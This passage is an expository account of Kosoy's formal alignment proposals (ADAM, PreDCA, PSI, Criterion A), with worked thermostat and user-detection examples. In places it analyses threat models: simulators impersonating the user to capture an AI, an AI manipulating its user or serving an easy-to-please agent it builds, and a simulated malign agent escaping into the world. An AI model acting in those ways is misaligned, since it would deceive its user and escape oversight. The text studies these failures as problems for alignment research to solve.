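Here $U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)$ is the utility the agent would achieve by following $\pi$, and $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The base-2 logarithm of the candidate's score is $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$, so the probability of $U$ doubles with each extra bit of difficulty $g(G\mid U)$ and halves with each extra bit of description length $K(U)$.

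The 2023 version is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It applies to Cartesian agents, and it infers what the agent believes as well as what it wants:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big).$$

- $\pi$ is the policy to be scored, and $U$ is a computable utility function that gives every infinite history a value between 0 and 1.
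- $M$ is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. The prior $\zeta_M$ gives an environment more probability the shorter its program is in that language.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ in an environment drawn from $\zeta_M$.
- $\pi'$ stands for any policy that does at least as well as $\pi$, and the minimum is the length of the shortest one.
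- $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes both the utility function and the language.
- The supremum is the highest score that any pair of $U$ and $M$ reaches or approaches.

Because $M$ costs bits too, nobody can get a high score by giving the agent contrived beliefs.

ADAM measures difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that does as well, while the 2021 measure uses the share of random policies that do. If the baseline $\xi$ favours short programs, the shortest such policy accounts for some of that share, so the 2021 measure can't be much larger than ADAM's. It could be smaller if a great many longer policies also do well. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two ever differ by more than a constant.

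Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier measured intelligence by an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Their measure assumes a particular goal. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* objects that a paperclip maximiser isn't stupid just because it produces few staples. The Legg-Hutter measure also depends heavily on the programming language used to define simplicity. In some languages, the agent with the highest score repeats one action forever because any other action risks permanently low reward. By contrast, changing the language changes ADAM by at most a constant.

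AIXI has an infinite score. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own description, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits of a policy that contribute to its agency. Complexity alone shouldn't be enough for a high score. Generating a policy by tossing coins will almost certainly produce a very complex one, but Kosoy conjectures that its expected score is at most roughly the length of the program that turns the tosses into a policy.

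### The thermostat

Suppose a thermostat's policy determines whether it heats the room for every possible record of times and temperatures, and the policy's shortest description takes 1,000 bits. For simplicity, we assume the prior is known. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Candidate utility function | Shortest policy that does as well | Description of the utility function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
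| Do exactly what this thermostat does | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | 300 bits | 50 bits | 250 |

Under the contrived utility function, only the thermostat's own policy is good enough, but the function takes as many bits to describe as the policy. The sensible goal, keeping the room at 20 degrees, takes only 50 bits to describe, and a 300-bit policy would achieve it as well as the thermostat's does. By the 2022 formula, the odds in favour of the sensible goal are $2^{250}$ to 1, or about $10^{75}$ to 1. The other 700 bits of the thermostat's policy are quirks, such as which of two equally good minutes it switches on at.

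A utility function gets a high score if success is much easier to specify than to achieve. This is true of most things we would call goals. For example, a thermometer is enough to check whether a draughty room is at 20 degrees, but keeping it there requires some knowledge of how the room loses heat.

### How the wrong utility function can win

Small changes to the example are enough to give the wrong answer. Each score in the table is again the difficulty of doing as well minus the length of the description.

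| Change to the example | Score of the right goal | Score of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| The right goal is hard to describe | "Keep the occupants comfortable": 600 − 400 = 200 | "Keep the room at 20 degrees": 300 − 50 = 250 |
| The thermostat fails every Sunday | "20 degrees every day": 60 − 50 = 10 | "20 degrees except on Sundays": 300 − 80 = 220 |
| All policies are equally likely in the baseline | "Keep the room at 20 degrees": 6,000 − 50 = 5,950 | "Do exactly what this thermostat does": 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 |

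In the comfort example, the thermostat allows for humidity, draughts and the number of people in the room, so a policy now needs 600 bits to do as well, but describing comfort takes 400. The thermostat would have to be more than 50 bits better at comfort for the method to infer the right goal. Most of what people care about is hard to describe, so this error would be common with people who aren't very good at getting what they want.

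The Sunday example is worse, because more data wouldn't help. A fault leaves the heating off every Sunday, so the thermostat now does badly enough at "20 degrees every day" that a crude 60-bit policy can match it. Adding "except on Sundays" makes the goal 30 bits longer, but the thermostat does excellently by that goal. An AI that adopted it would have no reason to heat the room on Sundays. In general, the method mistakes a fault for a goal if describing the fault adds fewer bits than the fault removes from the difficulty of matching the agent. People's habitual mistakes often meet this condition, because they are easy to describe and make people much worse at achieving their goals.

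The remaining example concerns the 2021 measure and has a simple solution. Suppose the thermostat can face 10,000 situations and chooses on or off in each. If every combination of choices is equally likely in the baseline $\xi$, the chance of drawing the thermostat's exact policy is $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the measure adds 10,000 bits to the contrived utility function's score and subtracts only 1,000. A commenter on a summary of PreDCA pointed out that a uniform baseline might similarly give a person the goal of acting exactly like a copy of their own brain. If the baseline favours short programs instead, the chance of drawing the thermostat's policy is about $2^{-1{,}000}$, and the score returns to zero. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends a baseline of this kind.

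### When a short program can search for an answer

The scores also rely on the assumption that a good policy needs a long description. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that this isn't true of programs that explicitly search for the best action. Suppose a general search program takes 150 bits. Adding the 50-bit goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees gives a policy of about 200 bits, plus a few to specify how long to search. If this policy does as well as the thermostat, the thermostat's score drops from 250 to little more than 150. A program that searches a trillion times longer would control the temperature far better, but its description might be only a few bits longer, so its score would hardly rise.

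Kosoy agreed that this was important and said it was why she regards the present version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize computation. She had already sketched one, in which a short program produces a circuit and the circuit chooses the actions. The penalty on a policy is a weighted sum of the length of the program, the time and memory needed to produce the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. Producing the circuit corresponds roughly to training an AI system, and running it to using the trained system.

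The times enter as logarithms. Finding a 30-digit binary password by trying every possibility takes about a billion steps, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, so searching for the password adds about as much to a program's complexity as writing the password into it. Under this measure, a policy that achieves a goal can be far more complex than a description of the goal, even if a short search program would eventually find the policy. The contrived utility function still gets a score of about zero, because it is as complex as the policy.

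### The uniqueness conjecture

Finding the highest score is useful only if the utility functions that reach it, or come close, largely agree. They won't agree for a rock. Its policy, "do nothing", may take 10 bits to describe, so no utility function can score much more than 10, and a different programming language could easily change how they rank. Kosoy accepts this because she thinks a rock has no correct utility function. She hopes the inferred utility function becomes stable for policies with high scores.

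She stated a precise conjecture for the extreme case, in which the policy is perfect. Suppose the agent's prior is known, and the same policy is AIXI (that is, it maximises expected utility under this prior) for two computable utility functions, $u$ and $v$. Then the two should be *locally equivalent*. Around every infinite history $x$ there should be a neighbourhood $V$, a positive number $\alpha$ and a number $\beta$ such that

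$$u(y)=\alpha\,v(y)+\beta\quad\text{for every }y\in V.$$

A neighbourhood here contains all the histories that begin with the same first $n$ steps as $x$, for some $n$. So after enough steps, the two utility functions should differ only in their unit and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may depend on the steps so far.

A reader asked whether one could replace a utility function with its square, which ranks all outcomes in the same order. Kosoy answered that this changes the expected values. Suppose an agent can either take an outcome worth 0.6 for certain or toss a coin between outcomes worth 1 and 0. It takes the certain outcome, because the coin toss has an expected value of 0.5. After squaring, the certain outcome is worth 0.36 and the coin toss is still worth 0.5, so the agent would toss the coin. An observer could therefore tell the two functions apart from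 the agent's policy.

The same reader then asked whether one could change the utility of something the agent never does. Kosoy replied that this makes the conjecture "obviously false". Suppose the perfect policy never opens a certain valve. Let $v$ equal $u$ while the valve stays closed, and 0 in every history after the agent opens it. The policy is still optimal for $v$, since the change only makes opening the valve less attractive. But $v$ is constant across the histories with an open valve, so if $u$ varies across them, no positive $\alpha$ can make $v$ match $u$.

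In a note added to the conjecture, Kosoy wrote that it is false as stated but that other versions might be true. She suggested some possible repairs, none of which is yet a theorem. Before ADAM, she had tried a weaker statement that doesn't require the utility functions to match. In this version, if a policy is highly intelligent with respect to two different combinations of utility function and prior, the best policy for either combination should be nearly the best for the other. An AI could then serve the agent well without knowing which combination was correct. Kosoy came to think that her formal statement of this was false too, though a different version might work.

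Physicalism adds another difficulty, because the conjecture concerns a policy with an infinite score. Physicalist intelligence is undefined for an uncomputable agent and finite for any agent that has a program. Kosoy and Appel expect that there are physicalist agents with arbitrarily high finite scores. These agents would read their own source code and search for a nearly optimal policy. A physicalist theorem would have to establish how quickly the ambiguity shrinks as the score rises.

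### What other theories allow one to infer

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse points out that inferring preferences from behaviour always requires a *behavioural model*, an account of how preferences lead to actions. A perfectly accurate model of a person would amount to knowing how to build a general intelligence, so the model will always be partly wrong. He therefore asks whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If it can, he thinks we should probably give up on inferring rewards from behaviour.

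One of his examples is a model that assumes the wrong kind of discounting. Suppose someone prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. *Hyperbolic* discounting explains both choices. If a delay of $t$ days divides the value of money by $1+0.2t$, the £110 is worth about £92 in the first choice, less than the £100. In the second, the £110 is worth about £15.3 and the £100 about £14.3. Under *exponential* discounting, which most theories assume, each extra day reduces value by the same proportion, so nobody would reverse their preference. A learner that assumes exponential discounting must attribute the reversal to noise or to a special value of having money today. An AI that settled on the second explanation might arrange for the person to be paid early at great expense.

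Skalse also shows why the size of an error in a reward function is hard to measure. Suppose two functions both give 0 for a cold room, but one gives 1 for a warm room and the other gives 1,000. The numbers are far apart, but both functions lead to the same choices. If the functions instead give 0.001 and −0.001 for a warm room, the numbers are almost equal but lead to opposite choices. A useful measure of distance therefore has to compare the preferences that the functions produce. His work with co-authors includes such a measure, along with studies of how sensitive inference is to a wrong behavioural model. One of the papers he lists concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". A learned reward function can be accurate on nearly all the training data, and an agent that maximises it may still seek out the rare cases where it is wrong.

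Several of Skalse's papers deal with *partial identifiability*, where the data rule out some reward functions but leave others that fit equally well. Suppose a cook's kitchen has one door. An observer can't tell whether the cook also gets 5 units of reward for entering through the door and loses 5 for leaving through it, since the two almost cancel over a long period. The ambiguity is harmless as long as everybody uses the door. But if a robot that can climb out of the window wrongly adopts the version with these extra rewards, it will keep entering through the door and leaving through the window, because it gains 5 units each time and avoids the loss.

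ADAM also contains a behavioural model, though a much less specific one than a softmax or discounting rule. The model is that people are better at achieving what they want than any policy with a short description would be. This is wrong for the thermostat that fails on Sundays, where a fault that takes 30 bits to describe was enough to change the inferred goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a theory of when one can treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs. It starts from an earlier definition, which says that a system is an "as-if agent" relative to some theory of rationality if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that theory recommends. The same system may therefore be an agent relative to one theory of rationality but not another, whereas Kosoy uses expected utility from the start. The theory of rationality in the paper is simpler than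 utility theory, since the agent only tries to make some goal event as probable as possible. For our thermostat, the goal event might be that the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees all night.

*Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* suggests postponing the search for goals. It proposes first measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gathering energy, and then looking for other differences between equally intelligent agents. The difference between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would look like a difference in final goals. What distinguishes a mouse might not look like a final goal, because its brain may contain learned estimates of how good each situation is without a separate utility function that produces them.

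The same essay describes how an observer's understanding of physics could mislead them about an agent's goals. Suppose an observer who knows only Newtonian mechanics watches an agent build quantum computers. The machines do nothing special under Newtonian mechanics, so the observer might conclude that the agent strongly values certain arrangements of matter for their own sake. Kosoy's utility functions over computations avoid such disagreements about what there is to value, but an AI could still mistake a tool for a goal if it doesn't understand what the tool is for.

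### Doing better than the original

Kosoy uses the word *superimitation* for what an AI should do with the utility function it infers. The AI, the "imitator", receives the policy of another agent, the "original", and pursues the original's goals much more effectively than the original does. In most research on learning from behaviour, the goal is only for the AI to do as well as the original, or better by making fewer random errors.

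In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that proving a version of the uniqueness conjecture would still leave a difficulty. The AI can presumably infer the utility function exactly only if the original is perfect, and then the AI can't improve on it. If the original is imperfect, the AI could do better, but errors in the inferred utility function may cancel the gain. For example, suppose a person achieves 0.80 out of a possible 1 by her own utility function. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong version might achieve 0.75 by the true one, so she would do better alone. If she achieved 0.99 instead, the AI could infer her goals more accurately, but it might still achieve only 0.98.

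The imitator therefore needs some advantage that the original lacks. One possibility is to give it more ways to act and observe, such as many cameras and arms, with a rule that translates what the AI sees and does through them into what the person would see and do. However, if utility depends on observations, the AI would get as much utility from its own view of a pleasant dinner as the person would from eating it.

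Alternatively, the AI could work alongside the person, watching everything she sees and does, and try to maximise her utility. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, except that the AI knows her whole policy beforehand. Kosoy notes that the result is an "experience machine", because the AI can raise the person's utility by controlling what she sees, whether or not any of it is real. It is also unclear how to build a machine that observes everything a person perceives and does.

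A solution to the value ontology problem might remove the trouble with illusions, since utility would no longer depend on what anyone observes. But Kosoy would still find it disappointing if an AI surpassed people only because it had better cameras and arms. Such an AI would probably be no match for one that could also think better.

She prefers a better computer as the source of the imitator's advantage. She describes a *metacognitive agent* as one that can run programs and see their outputs, as well as act on and observe the outside world. Its policy specifies which programs it would run and what it would do with each possible output. The imitator can have the same goals as the original and a faster computer, or one that can run programs the original never could.

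This offers a way out of the difficulty, because an agent can use a slow computer perfectly and still leave much room for improvement. Kosoy's example of declining a chess game against Kasparov shows how this might work. Her reasons were unclear from the refusal alone, but her full policy also specifies what she would do if a program had just shown her how to win. If she would then accept, she declined only because she was afraid of losing, and an AI that has such a program can play for her. Kosoy expects the mathematics to concern a limit in which both agents can eventually run every computation, but the imitator can do so faster.

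Kosoy also argues that the method is less behaviourist than it sounds. If a policy includes the programs an agent runs and what it does with the results, it covers something like conscious thought as well as outward behaviour. She speculates that ADAM might treat part of a person's inner life as input and output of this kind. But nobody can observe such a policy by watching the person, so the AI has to get it by locating the person's program among the computations that the universe runs.

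In 2023, superimitation was still an idea without a theorem, and the counterexample to the uniqueness conjecture is a particular problem for it. The original agent never opens the valve, so what happens afterwards doesn't matter to it. An imitator with a better computer may find that opening the valve is an excellent plan under one of the two utility functions and worthless under the other.

### Do humans have a utility function?

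Critics often tell Kosoy that this can't apply to people, because people are inconsistent and have no utility function. They usually point to behavioural economics, which has described many ways people choose irrationally. Kosoy suspects that much of this research doesn't replicate. Her main answer, though, is that people who learn they are behaving irrationally change what they do, unless the mistake matters too little to be worth correcting. She concludes that irrational behaviour comes from noise or from a lack of information or computing power, and isn't part of what people want.

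That is plausible for the malaria donor. If she would switch to a better charity on learning that hers wastes the money, her policy contains evidence that she cares about the patients. But ADAM may give this evidence little weight. It averages performance over environments according to their prior probability, so if there is a 1% chance that anyone tells her, her response affects only about 1% of the average. A mistake she would correct immediately could therefore still look like a goal if she is unlikely to be told about it.

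Kosoy also argues, without relying on psychology, that anybody who asks whether an AI is "aligned" or "safe", or which design we ought to choose, already assumes that people have reasonably definite values and can act on them. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without any trouble even though it isn't exactly defined, since it isn't clear which particles belong to the Sun. Some critics suggest that a person is several agents, or has preferences that change over time. Kosoy replies that the theory may need to be extended, or that the several agents may cooperate so well that they behave like one. She would start with the simplest model and give it up only once she understood it well and it had clearly failed.

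Her argument works against critics who want aligned AI but say that people have no values at all. It doesn't show that a person's values amount to a single utility function, or that ADAM would find it. The comparison with the Sun also leaves out that a powerful optimiser can magnify small differences. Moving the Sun's centre of mass by a metre has no noticeable effect on the Earth's orbit. But suppose somebody's choices fit two utility functions equally well, one that puts slightly more weight on a long life and one that puts slightly more on a pleasant life. In an ordinary life, the two would rarely favour different choices. An AI that could keep the person alive for a thousand years in mild discomfort would have to choose between them, and the person's policy may not determine which is right.

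Kosoy wants to develop the theory, compare it with intuition and cognitive science, and find where it fails, rather than claim that philosophy can decide the matter. This approach is sensible for research, but an AI that acts on an inferred utility function also needs a bound on how much a person can lose because the model is only roughly right. Neither ADAM nor the uniqueness conjecture provides one.

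## Finding the user and acting on the user's utility

An AI that can infer a utility function from a policy still has to know whose policy to use. Besides the user, the universe contains strangers, animals, other AIs and perhaps aliens, and many more agents lived in the past. In Kosoy's 2022 and 2023 protocols, the AI looks for the user largely by examining how each agent affects it.

Suppose Ruth, who gives money to fight malaria, sits alone in a room with a terminal. At nine o'clock she presses a key that starts the AI. The AI prints characters on the screen and watches her through a camera beside it. Omar, the engineer who wrote the program, is at home. Ruth's cat is in the next room, where the power cable is.

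### Who could have prevented the AI from existing

Kosoy described PreDCA in 2022 as a set of mathematical definitions. Tamsin Leake, who summarised Kosoy's talk on the protocol in *PreDCA*, explains that one could give an AI these definitions as they stand. The AI would then work out how accurately it needs to know each quantity and how to compute it, so it wouldn't go through every possible universe.

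By these definitions, each hypothesis determines which agents it contains. The bridge transform identifies the programs that the universe runs, and a program counts as an agent if it scores highly enough on Kosoy's measure of agency.

Kosoy calls an agent a *precursor* of the AI if the agent could have prevented the AI from existing, meaning that it has some policy under which the universe would never have run the AI's program. Ruth is a precursor because she could have left the key alone, and Omar is one because he could have written a different program. The cat is also a precursor, because it could have gnawed through the cable. So are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago, and Ruth's great-grandmother, who could have decided not to have children.

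A robot that the AI builds on the following day is not a precursor. Otherwise, the AI could build an agent that is very easy to please and serve that agent instead of Ruth. When the AI looks for precursors, it leaves its own policy open and considers only programs that definitely run, so it won't even find the robot if the robot exists only under some of its policies.

### When a hypothesis already fixes what the user does

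The definition of a precursor has a gap. Suppose that under some hypothesis, Ruth presses the key at nine. To find out whether she is a precursor, the AI has to consider whether it would still have run if she hadn't pressed the key. It would normally keep only the part of the hypothesis in which she doesn't press it, but there is no such part, so the AI can't tell whether it would have run.

Kosoy calls this ordinary method a *hard counterfactual*. It makes sense only for events that the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can safely assume that its own future actions are open, but it can't assume the same about Ruth's.

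Leaving Ruth's choice completely open causes a different problem. The AI plans for the worst case, which may well be that Ruth never starts it. Nothing the AI does makes any difference in that case, so the hypothesis would have practically no influence on its decisions.

Kosoy thought there was a plausible way around both problems, because Ruth's choice may depend on what she expects the AI to do. Ruth would start an AI she expects to fight malaria, but not one she expects to rob her. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to what it predicts they will choose, and infra-Bayesian agents can handle such problems. The AI's policy then affects whether Ruth starts it, and the definition works.

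She also proposed *soft counterfactuals*, which don't depend on Ruth's reasons. A *coarsening* of a hypothesis is a hypothesis that allows everything the original allows and possibly more. The AI takes all the coarsenings of the original, weighted by simplicity as usual, applies the counterfactual to the whole collection, and rescales the weights of those that remain.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Weight if Ruth doesn't press the key | Does the AI run? |
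|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth presses the key and the AI runs | 2% | 0 | – |
| The AI runs exactly if Ruth presses the key | 3% | 75% | No |
| Ruth may press the key, and the AI may run | 1% | 25% | Unknown |

In this illustration, most of the weight ends up on a hypothesis in which the AI doesn't run, so Ruth looks like a precursor after all. Kosoy doesn't set a threshold for such partial answers in her sketch, and she leaves aside agents that exist only with some probability. One of her main concerns about PreDCA was that the definition of precursors might have major conceptual holes. She wrote that informal analysis might help, but that real confidence would require more mathematics, including a theory of how several physicalist agents interact.

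### Discarding hypotheses and helping the humans

The AI next classifies the precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant.

| Agent | How it could have prevented the AI | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | By not pressing the key | Benign |
| Omar | By writing a different program | Benign |
| The cat | By gnawing through the cable | Irrelevant |
| An earlier AI that Omar used | By writing faulty code | Irrelevant |
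| Beings who simulate the whole scene | By not running the simulation | Malign |

The AI discards any hypothesis that contains even one malign precursor. The simulators in a malign simulation hypothesis can't easily avoid being precursors, since the AI exists only because they chose to run the simulation.

Kosoy suggested that the classifier could use an agent's intelligence score and computing resources, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. According to *PreDCA*, the user's intelligence score should lie in the range expected of humans, which should exclude superintelligent simulators. For example, if people scored between 200 and 400 bits and the simulators scored 5,000, the two would be easy to tell apart.

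The classifier only has to catch enough malign hypotheses to remove most of their total probability. If malign hypotheses start with 40% of the probability and the classifier removes 99% of that share, they make up less than 1% of what remains. This works only if physicalism has already removed most of the simulators' advantage, since a Cartesian AI might favour a simulation so strongly that removing 99% would not help.

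The AI then infers the utility functions of the benign precursors and maximises an aggregate of them. Because a utility function has no natural unit, the AI must put the functions on a common scale before combining them across hypotheses. Kosoy's alternative was a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. The AI would adopt a policy, or a random choice between policies, that no other option could beat in a majority vote.

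Neither rule solves the problem that far too many people are precursors. Ruth's great-grandmother qualifies as one just as Ruth does, and so does nearly every human who ever lived, and perhaps some of their hominid ancestors.

### One user in a short causal loop

PSI serves a single user, whom *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies by a short and tight causal loop with the AI. In Kosoy's example, the AI starts running in a room with the user, who can see everything it prints, and the AI can use a camera to observe much of what the user does. Nobody else has such a close connection to the AI in its first moments.

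The method first appeared in 2022 as an addition to PreDCA. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It measures one agent's influence on another by supposing that the first acts at random and calculating how much the second agent's observations reveal about those actions.

If the AI prints one of 64 characters at random, Ruth sees it on the screen and learns all 6 bits of the AI's choice. If Ruth presses one of 64 keys at random while the camera shows only which quarter of the keyboard her hand is over, the AI learns 2 of the 6 bits. Kosoy expected such an asymmetry, since no camera can record every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain.

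Timing distinguishes Ruth from everyone else. The AI's first character reaches her almost at once, and the camera shows her reaction about a second later. Omar might read the log that evening. A response from aliens 100 light years away would take at least 200 years to reach the AI. If the protocol allows ten seconds for the whole loop, only Ruth can complete it.

Physicalism lets us define this loop without mentioning screens or cameras. If the AI had printed B instead of A, the universe would have run Ruth's program on the input "sees B" instead of "sees A". The output of the AI's program therefore controls the input to Ruth's program. Kosoy sketched a way to calculate such dependencies by applying the bridge transform a second time, to the information about which programs run.

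PSI discards every hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. In a footnote, Kosoy warns that the threshold for agency must be set correctly and that no agent other than the user can be in the room. For example, if a fly in view of the camera passed the threshold, the true hypothesis would contain two users. The AI would discard it and be left with only false hypotheses.

Omar has no direct influence on a PSI agent's goals. The agent helps him only as far as Ruth would want it to. Kosoy leaves extending PSI to groups of people for later, but speculates that this may be unnecessary, because the AI could arrange cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation.

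### Using only the user's past

Once the AI has found Ruth, it infers her utility function from her as she was before it began to influence her. Leake describes the user in PreDCA as an "instant-agent", a person at a single moment before the AI exists. If the AI persuades Ruth at noon that malaria doesn't matter, it still has to act on the utility function she had at nine o'clock, when she thought malaria did matter. The AI therefore gains nothing by manipulating her, whereas an AI that takes its reward from her reports has a reason to influence them.

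The AI still has access to Ruth's whole policy, because in this framework she is a program, and the program also determines what she would do after nine. But many programs fit what she did before nine. One behaves exactly like her until then and presses random keys afterwards. In *PreDCA*, the AI picks the program that scores highest as an agent, which should exclude the random-key program because it takes extra instructions to describe and is worse at getting anything done. PSI would probably also use description length to choose between equivalent programs.

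Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA in 2022, worried about locking in the values one person holds at one time. He expected the user's utility function to leave many decisions to future generations, but thought it would still shape the future in subtler ways. A method that infers values from messy behaviour might be unable to distinguish something everybody agrees on from a quirk of our civilisation.

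Kosoy replied that she didn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she wants to maximise her present preferences, which may already include the long-term flourishing of humanity. This answer works for Ruth if she wants people to be able to change their minds and the AI correctly infers that. If the AI misses that part of her values, Ruth will have no authority to correct it a year later.

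### Choosing what to do

For the simplest version of PSI, the full specification is short.

1. In each hypothesis, find all the agents.
2. Among them, find the user.
3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using in each hypothesis the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

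In our scenario, the AI finds many candidates, including Ruth, Omar and the cat, and selects Ruth as the user because of the loop through the screen and camera. It infers that she cares about malaria patients and compares policies by what they would do for those patients. Like PreDCA, this approach specifies what the AI should optimise, but someone still has to find a practical algorithm that approximates it.

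Kosoy thinks step 5 is probably not the best way to combine the hypotheses. Suppose two of them are equally likely, and the user is Ruth in one and Omar in the other. The AI ignores each user's preferences about the other's universe, although Ruth, for example, may care about malaria patients in Omar's.

An optional addition therefore lets the candidate users bargain. The AI infers each one's beliefs as well as their utility function, and treats the policy from step 5 as what happens if they can't agree. For example, two users might each get a utility of 0.50 from that policy. If the AI could give up 0.05 of the local user's utility in each universe to add 0.20 to the other user's, both would end up with 0.65.

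Kosoy proposes *Nash bargaining*, which selects the policy with the largest product of gains. Here the product is $0.15\times0.15=0.0225$. A deal that gave Ruth a gain of 0.30 and Omar a gain of 0.05 would not be selected, because its product is only 0.015. Such cooperation between parties who can never communicate is called acausal trade.

### What would count as alignment

Kosoy's 2023 text also proposes a formal standard, Criterion A. An AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. With $U$ for the user's utility function and $B$ for their beliefs, the AI's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

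$$\mathbb{E}_{B}[U\mid\pi]\approx\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{B}[U\mid\pi'].$$

Kosoy already used the same idea in Dialogic RL, where she measured regret by the user's beliefs. She argues that someone choosing an AI can only choose by their own beliefs and values, so this is the AI it would be rational for them to run.

Ruth might want an AI with more accurate beliefs than hers. The criterion allows this, because the AI can start from her beliefs and see more evidence. Suppose she thinks it is 60% likely that mosquito nets save more lives per pound than vaccines. The AI reads clinic reports that would be nine times as likely if vaccines saved more than if nets did. It lowers the 60% to about 14% and pays for vaccines, as she would have done if she had read the reports.

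The criterion has two parts. *Axiological alignment* means that the AI has the right utility function, and Kosoy considers it roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. *Epistemic alignment* means that the AI starts with beliefs sufficiently similar to the user's, and she argues that it implies *inner alignment*, the absence of malign agents among the models an AI learns. An AI whose initial beliefs differ too much from Ruth's might settle on a hypothesis she would never accept, and that hypothesis might contain an agent with plans of its own.

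A malign simulation hypothesis is one example. In another, an AI that can run programs is certain that running them never has side effects, so it may simulate a malign agent that escapes into the real world.

For axiological alignment, Kosoy has to decide what kind of agent Ruth is. She considers three possibilities:

- **Both Ruth and the AI are physicalists.** This is the most uniform version, but in the original framework neither of them could regard any computation as bad in itself. Kosoy would have to explain why that is true of people's considered values, or change the framework.
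- **Ruth is Cartesian and the AI is "transcartesian".** The AI would give a privileged place in the universe to Ruth instead of itself. Kosoy had only an early sketch of how to formalise this.
- **Ruth is Cartesian and the AI is a physicalist.** The AI would have to translate her utility function into its own terms, and would lose her wish that certain computations never run. Kosoy hopes the loss is small, because the AI has no strong incentive to run them.

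Her later proposal to remove the monotonicity principle would help with both versions in which the AI is a physicalist, but it leaves open whether people are physicalists.

### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

Kosoy claims that PSI is the only protocol she knows of with an account of robust inner alignment, and that it achieves this without greatly restricting the AI's knowledge or methods. The account depends on the unproved *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, which is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will converge to similar beliefs.

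Cartesian agents don't generally agree in this way. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to deceive her, so she should take the idea of living in a simulation more seriously than he does. Even if both come to believe they live in simulations, they will probably believe in different simulators, Alice in ones interested in her point of view and Bob in ones interested in his.

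Now suppose the AI and Ruth are both physicalists, and the AI considers a hypothesis in which simulators want to deceive it. The AI can see Ruth through the camera, so the simulators have to simulate her too. If their simulation of her is detailed enough, it runs her program, and Ruth, as a physicalist, must consider that she may be in the simulation. She and the AI should therefore find the hypothesis about equally plausible.

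If the conjecture is true, every hypothesis the AI comes to believe contains Ruth as its user, and she would believe it too, given the same evidence and better reasoning. Kosoy concluded in 2022 that PreDCA might then need no explicit filter for malign hypotheses. But the conjecture only guarantees that Ruth and the AI would agree, and they could agree on something false. If the evidence led both of them to believe in the simulators, an AI that did what the simulators wanted could still satisfy Criterion A.

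The 2022 version of the argument included a further condition that might be necessary, that the two agents have similar utility functions. This would make the argument circular, since proving that the AI comes to share Ruth's values would require assuming that it already does. Kosoy said that this might make the argument "a useless tautology", or that there might be a favourable way out. She compared it to programs that cooperate with each other if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Such a proof also looks circular, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the programs can find one. The 2023 statement of the conjecture doesn't include the condition.

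Ruth's prior also has to be similar to the AI's. Kosoy hopes they differ only as much as two programming languages do. If it takes 20 bits to translate one language into the other, the AI's prior probability for a hypothesis may differ from Ruth's by a factor of about a million. Evidence can correct this as long as every mistake is reversible. But if Ruth gives a 10% chance that a new drug does permanent harm and the AI gives it one in ten million, the AI may distribute the drug before it has learned anything about the danger.

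Kosoy acknowledges that the difference between priors matters when there are traps, though perhaps not critically. She suggests that PSI may have to make more use of the beliefs it infers from the user.

### Simulators who pass as the user

Soto tested the protocol by asking how simulators could take Ruth's place. They might run the simulation slowly to read the AI's output before the simulated Ruth did. They could also make microscopic changes to what the AI sees that depended on their own moment-to-moment behaviour. The tightest causal loop would then run through the simulators.

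Kosoy answered that every agent with a loop below the threshold counts as a user, not only the one with the tightest loop. Under this hypothesis, both Ruth and the simulators are users, so the AI discards it.

Soto then suggested that the simulators might push Ruth over the threshold while staying below it themselves. Kosoy replied that the simulation must reproduce everything the AI can see, including how Ruth responds to it, or the AI's observations will refute the hypothesis. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail, such as what happens inside Ruth's brain, and that the simulators could introduce delays there. But a small delay would leave her below the threshold. With a limit of ten seconds and a loop of one second, they would have to delay her by more than nine seconds, which the camera would show.

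Kosoy was more worried about a simulation of Ruth so crude that it doesn't contain an agent. An animated figure might look just like a woman at a terminal on camera, and the simulators could then be the only agents in the loop. She suggested extending the definition of an agent to cover such simulations. She also thought it possible that any simulation good enough to fool the AI would have to be an agent with goals like Ruth's, in which case the definition wouldn't need to change.

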